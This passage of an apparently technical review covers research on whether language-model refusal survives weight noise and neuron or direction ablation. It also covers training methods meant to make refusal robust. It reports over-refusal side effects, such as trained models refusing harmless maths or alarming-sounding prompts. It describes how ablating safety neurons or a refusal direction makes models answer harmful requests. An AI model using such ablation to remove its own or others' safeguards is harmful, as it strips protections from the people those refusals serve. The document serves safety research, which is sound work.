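Adding random noise to a model's weights shows the effect of a typical change, not the most harmful one. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, tested both kinds of change in a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model. Llama and Qwen tolerated as much random noise before losing safety as before losing basic language ability, but Mistral lost safety with much less noise. The researchers then searched for the most harmful direction in which to change the weights, keeping the change the same size. A small step in that direction destroyed every ability they tested in all three models.

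Chen, Dong and colleagues also derive a guarantee that links the two cases. It applies to a version of the model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every weight. If that version scores p on a test with a maximum of 1, then moving the original weights a distance D in any direction leaves an average score of at least

Φ(z(p) − D/σ)

With p = 0.9 and D equal to σ, the guaranteed score is 0.61. The basin found for safety in the Qwen model has σ = 0.003. Zeroing a single weight of 0.02 moves the model almost seven times that far, which reduces the guaranteed score to practically zero. So in practice, a wide basin guarantees nothing about an ablation that removes whole neurons.

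Noise can also make a better-aligned model look more fragile. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) compared a model before and after safety training. Doubling the noise damaged general prediction about equally in both versions, raising perplexity from 10 to about 22. On two of three safety measures, unsafe answers rose by 6 to 7 points in the original and by 13 to 15 points in the safety-trained version, which was still safer. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, which added noise to activations instead of weights, likewise reports that deeper safety training gave no extra protection.

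Refusal may also vary more than other behaviours between random draws. When Badkur and Dak repeated their noise experiment with different random seeds, the standard deviation of the refusal results was 67.6% of their average, compared with less than 13% for general abilities. Part of that difference could come from dividing by the average, which exaggerates variation when few refusals remain. A threshold would also produce this variation. When margins average zero with a standard deviation of 2, adding 0.5 to them raises the refusal rate from 50% to 60%, while in model A it would raise the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Comparing two models on one noise seed could easily rank them in the wrong order.

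### What a fair comparison must report

Simko, Vajpayee and colleagues (2026), who built a common framework for testing how models withstand modification, note that existing results are hard to compare because they use different datasets, measures and settings. For ablation, researchers should first standardise tests of the intact models by giving each one the same requests, system prompt and rules for generating answers. They should then report the average refusal margin, its spread, and how often each model is judged to refuse harmful and harmless requests. For values other than refusal, they need a measure that doesn't saturate and a matching test on judgments that don't involve the value being studied.

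Researchers should also state what they count as a neuron and locate the neurons with at least two methods, since the choice of method can change the ranking. They should then test those neurons on separate prompts from a different source.

Researchers can ablate more and more neurons and plot the loss of the value commitment against the loss of general ability, measured by answers the model has to write. They can then compare families at the same level of general damage, since comparing them at a single number of ablated neurons isn't fair. For each curve, they need to run both zero and mean ablation, include several random controls, and search a second time for backups. Where prompts come in matched pairs, they should also report the dose.

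Shortcuts for measuring sensitivity, such as the feed-forward ratio that Palo Alto Networks proposes as a fragility score, can only be as reliable as the ablation losses used to validate them.

The number of models limits what any of these measurements can establish. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with five models only a perfect ranking is enough. Models from one family share much of their design and training, so six Qwen models provide less independent evidence than six models from different developers. Each family also needs to include both strongly and weakly aligned models. If all the strongly aligned models came from one family and the weakly aligned ones from another, a difference in sensitivity could come from either alignment strength or architecture.

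## Whether training can make alignment survive ablation

Comparisons between model families can't separate alignment strength from everything else that differs between them. A better test is to give a copy of one model more alignment training, then ablate both versions. Architecture, size and pre-training are the same in both, so they can't explain a difference in the results.

Researchers have to search for safety neurons again in the retrained copy, because training may have moved refusal to other neurons. They also need to compare it with a copy given the same amount of some other training, since any fine-tuning could change which neurons matter. Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2026, mostly to build models whose refusals are hard to remove.

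### Several routes to refusal

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, consider refusal in current models fail-open, like a lock that releases when the power goes off, rather than fail-closed, like one that stays shut. In four Llama and Gemma models, removing a single direction from the hidden state raised the share of harmful requests answered from at most 2.5% to between 44% and 93%, even though other directions also contribute to refusal.

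Their training method works in rounds. Each round starts with a search for a direction that makes the current model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. The method then removes this direction and all those found earlier from the hidden state, at every layer and token, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. If q₁ to q_k are perpendicular directions of length one that together span everything found so far, the hidden state in round k becomes

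h′ = h − (h · q₁)q₁ − … − (h · q_k)q_k

The model can no longer express refusal along any of these directions, so training has to build refusal somewhere else. On harmless requests, training removes no directions and keeps the model's predictions close to the original's. Coalson and Hong ran up to ten rounds, and the finished model runs with no directions removed.

The control was a version of Llama 3 8B trained with only the newest direction removed in each round. When all ten directions were removed at once, the control answered 97% of harmful requests and the fully trained model answered 1%. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the fully trained model had been trained with exactly this removal.

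A fairer test is to search the trained models for new refusal directions. Coalson and Hong did this with four models and removed the directions one at a time. The models answered 2.5% of harmful requests on average, compared with about 75% for the original models. A simpler method, which trains models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, lowered the average to 12%, so much of the gain doesn't require several routes to refusal.

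### The neuron test

Coalson and Hong also tested whether models trained to survive the loss of directions would survive the loss of neurons. They located safety neurons with Wei and colleagues' subtraction method, which scores each weight by its size times the typical strength of its input, lists the top weights for harmful requests, and removes those that are also on the list for ordinary requests. They varied the lengths of both lists and recorded the highest accuracy a model could keep on six general tests at each level of harmful answering.

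Ablation made three of the four original models answer at least 85% of harmful prompts with a loss of accuracy under 8%. The trained versions of those three models lost about 19% before they first passed that level. The fourth model, Llama 3 8B, was the most resistant to begin with. Its original version answered 88% after a 13% loss of accuracy, while its trained version answered only 78% after a loss of nearly 25%.

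These losses are larger than they sound, because all six tests are multiple-choice and guessing would score about 37.5% on average. Llama 3 8B started at 61%, so losing a quarter of its accuracy left it with about a third of its lead over guessing. The harmfulness test counted any answer that didn't open with a stock refusal as harmful. A model this badly damaged may write nonsense, which would be counted as harmful, so the reported rates may overstate how often the trained models gave harmful help.

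### Redundancy or entanglement?

Coalson and Hong interpret the result as redundancy. If three separate groups of neurons can each produce refusal, someone has to remove three times as many neurons to end it, and the side effects add up. But training may have moved refusal onto neurons that ordinary tasks also need. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* makes this plausible because it found that safety and helpfulness already share many neurons. The subtraction method deliberately leaves such shared neurons in place, so it would then make a model look robust for a less interesting reason.

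Counting the units removed would help to decide between redundancy and entanglement. Suppose that removing 1,000 units ends refusal in the original model and lowers its accuracy by 5%. If redundancy is the explanation, ending refusal in the trained model should take perhaps 3,000 removals, with accuracy still falling by about 5% per thousand. Accuracy should fall by more per thousand if the explanation is entanglement. Coalson and Hong's curves plot accuracy against harmful answers, not against the number of units removed, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

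Another test would be to search for safety neurons, remove them, and repeat until the model stops refusing. If refusal depends on separate groups of neurons, this should reduce general ability little more than removing the same number of neurons chosen for an unrelated task. If refusal is entangled with general ability, no sequence of removals will stop it without a large loss of that ability.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, trained models to refuse while their most important refusal neurons and a changing random selection of the others were switched off. A Qwen2.5-7B trained this way kept refusing after two successive rounds of pruning, each of which found a different set of neurons. After the standard ablation, the model's accuracy fell by 1.4 points on science questions and rose by 1.1 on mathematics problems, and it still answered every harmless request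 in the check. These results favour redundancy over entanglement with general ability, at least for the neurons the search found. The model was still refusing when the pruning ended, so whatever sustained refusal at that point could still be entangled with general ability.

Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, went further with a small Llama model that they had trained by a similar method. Removing up to 2% of its feed-forward units, in order of their safety scores, left all 313 answers readable and at most 11 harmful. At 5%, 18 answers were harmful and about a third were unreadable. At 10%, none were readable. (A separate judge still counted 16 of those as harmful, so counts this small may be mostly error.)

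Removing units never eliminated refusal while the model could still write. Either entanglement or a large number of backups would explain this. Ying and colleagues don't report how many answers stayed readable when they removed random units, or how removing increasing numbers of units affected the original model. Without those figures, the collapse at 10% may only show that a model this small can't lose a tenth of its units and still write.

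### Pruning neurons during training

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) removes neurons rather than directions. Its method, ABS-Align, first runs the model on pairs of closely matched prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and ranks the gate and up values in the feed-forward blocks by how much they differ between the two. It freezes the top-ranked units and switches off the most important fifth of them. It then fine-tunes the rest of the model, apart from the first and last blocks, to prefer safe answers over harmful ones. Every 200 steps it switches off another fifth, until all the frozen units are off. At the end it restores them, so the finished model has its old safety neurons as well as whatever replaced them.

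The pruning is gradual because a model that loses all its safety neurons at once has little refusal left to build on and also loses some of its general ability. It starts with the most important neurons because a model that has lost only minor ones still refuses well and has little to learn.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko searched the finished models again and ablated what they found in five rounds. They scored the answers from 0 (refusal or no useful help) to 1 and took the worst of the five rounds for each request. The average fell from 0.71 to 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.81 to 0.11 in Llama 3 8B, from 0.74 to 0.33 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0.79 to 0.13 in Qwen3-4B. They ran their controls on the Gemma model.

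| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Harmfulness after ablation | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 0.52 | 7% |
| Random neurons pruned gradually | 0.50 | 6% |
| All safety neurons pruned at once | 0.38 | 3% |
| All pruned at once, then gradually restored | 0.31 | 3% |
| Safety neurons pruned gradually (ABS-Align) | 0.23 | 4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data therefore accounts for 0.19 of the total improvement of 0.48. Switching off the safety neurons during training adds 0.14, and doing so gradually adds another 0.15, though this last gain is the least certain. Doubling the length of training unexpectedly worsened the score, from 0.23 to 0.32, so differences of about 0.1 between versions may not mean much.

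Other groups' controls gave different results on how much the pruning matters. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, pruning safety neurons accounted for nearly all of the benefit. After ablation, their Qwen2.5-3B gave 225 harmful answers out of 313 if they had trained it with no neurons off, 217 with random neurons off, and 4 with safety neurons off. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave 279 harmful answers, and the full method reduced that to 9. Plain fine-tuning and the versions with only one kind of disruption achieved most of that reduction, with between 21 and 38 harmful answers. Ying and colleagues used only about 600 harmful requests and very small training steps, so their plain version may have changed the model too little to show what ordinary fine-tuning can do.

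Researchers also disagree about whether one list of neurons is enough. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that it was. *NeuronGuard*, which draws up a new list every 200 steps, reports that after ablation a Llama model gave harmful answers to 4% of requests with updated lists and 29% with a fixed one. Without protective training the figure was 89%, so the fixed list still provided most of the benefit.

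Protection can also depend on how the tester finds the neurons. After ABS-Align training, Qwen3-4B scored 0.13 for harmfulness against the search method used in training, but 0.44 against a second method that training had not used. The original model scored 0.89 against the second method, so training helped against both, but much less against the second.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tripled the number of pruning rounds, and no model's harmfulness score rose above 0.39. But they don't report the models' general ability after ablation, and an unreadable answer scores zero for harmfulness. The low scores could therefore reflect redundancy, entanglement or general damage to the models.

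### What the training costs

The easiest way for a model to keep refusing harmful requests after any ablation is to refuse everything. When Ying and colleagues left out the part of their training that preserves normal answers, harmful answers after ablation almost disappeared, but between 27 and 73 of 100 answers to school mathematics problems contained refusal phrases. None of the mathematics answers contained them when that part was included.

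ABS-Align hardly changed over-refusal. On 100 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer program, refusals rose from 2 to 4 in Gemma, stayed at 4 in Llama 3.2 3B, and fell from 5 to 1 in Llama 3 8B and from 3 to 1 in Qwen3-4B. The fine-tuning data included other prompts from the same collection, which probably helped keep refusals low. The largest drops in ability were 3.7 points on science questions in Llama 3 8B and 3.2 points on general knowledge in Llama 3.2 3B. All four models improved by 9 to 14 points on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

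Fail-closed training lowered average accuracy by at most 0.9 points in the five models, but it made some of them refuse more harmless requests. Compliance with 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B, although it hardly changed in Qwen2.5-14B. All five models still complied with at least 96% of ordinary requests. Some of the extra robustness in Gemma and Llama 2 may therefore come from a greater tendency to refuse anything suspicious.

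### Do strength and robustness rise together?

These methods are relevant to how alignment strength relates to sensitivity only if they also change how the intact model behaves. Fail-closed training could barely change this behavior on plain harmful requests, since the original models answered only 1 to 2.5% of them and the trained models answered none. On requests reworded or disguised to get past refusals, it cut the share answered from 28% to 1.6% on average, so the intact models did become more strongly aligned by this harder measure.

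ABS-Align's benchmark left more room for improvement because it includes harmful requests that the original models often answered. When these were phrased as simple questions, the share answered fell from 20% to 13% in Gemma, from 41% to 19% in Llama 3 8B, from 37% to 27% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 44% to 7% in Qwen3-4B. Over-refusal changed so little that a lower threshold for refusing can't explain the larger improvements. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B improved most on these questions and also gained the most robustness to ablation, though the same two models would lead on both measures by chance one time in six.

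Strength and robustness can evidently rise together, but both methods train for robustness directly, so their results don't show that stronger alignment alone makes a model harder to disturb. The relevant comparison is between a model and a copy that had only ordinary safety training. Xie and colleagues' tables include this comparison, with preference training as the ordinary method. The percentages below are the share of 313 answers judged not harmful, before and after ablation.

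| Model | Original | Retained share | With ordinary safety training | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81% → 21% | 0.26 | 98% → 44% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79% → 19% | 0.25 | 98% → 35% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% → 11% | 0.11 | 100% → 22% | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% → 14% | 0.14 | 100% → 19% | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97% → 33% | 0.34 | 99% → 58% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% → 44% | 0.45 | 99% → 93% | 0.94 |
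| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% → 29% | 0.29 | 100% → 55% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 100% → 80% | 0.80 | 100% → 93% | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 | 100% → 13% | 0.13 | 100% → 59% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, requests in pictures | 50% → 44% | 0.90 | 100% → 51% | 0.51 |

In all nine text-only models, the version with more safety training retained a larger share of its safe answers. This is the most direct support for the view that stronger alignment withstands more ablation, but it comes from a single set of experiments. Ying and colleagues print the same counts for the safety-trained versions and credit them to an earlier paper. The count for the untrained Gemma is also doubtful, because Ying and colleagues got 210 harmful answers from the same ablation, while Xie and colleagues report 62. The higher count would make the benefit of safety training in Gemma larger.

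A more serious limitation is that seven of the nine models already gave over 95% safe answers, so safety training could hardly raise their measured alignment. Training probably increased their refusal margins, which would explain why more refusals survived ablation, but the tables don't include margins. Only the two smallest Qwen models had much room to improve. After training, both kept a larger share of their safe answers under ablation, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's loss shrank only slightly, from 60 to 54 percentage points, and the 3-billion-parameter model's grew slightly, from 59 to 63.

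The model that reads requests in pictures had the most room to improve, but its gain from safety training was much smaller after ablation. Training added 158 safe answers in the intact model, but after ablation the trained version gave only 22 more than the original. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, by contrast, training added 55 safe answers before ablation and 73 after it. One possible explanation is that the picture model learned to send harmful pictures to safety neurons it already had for text, so its new refusals depended on the same few neurons. Ablating the original model's safety neurons in the trained copy, without searching for new ones, would test this. If the new refusals disappeared, the training had strengthened the model's alignment without making it rely on any new neurons.
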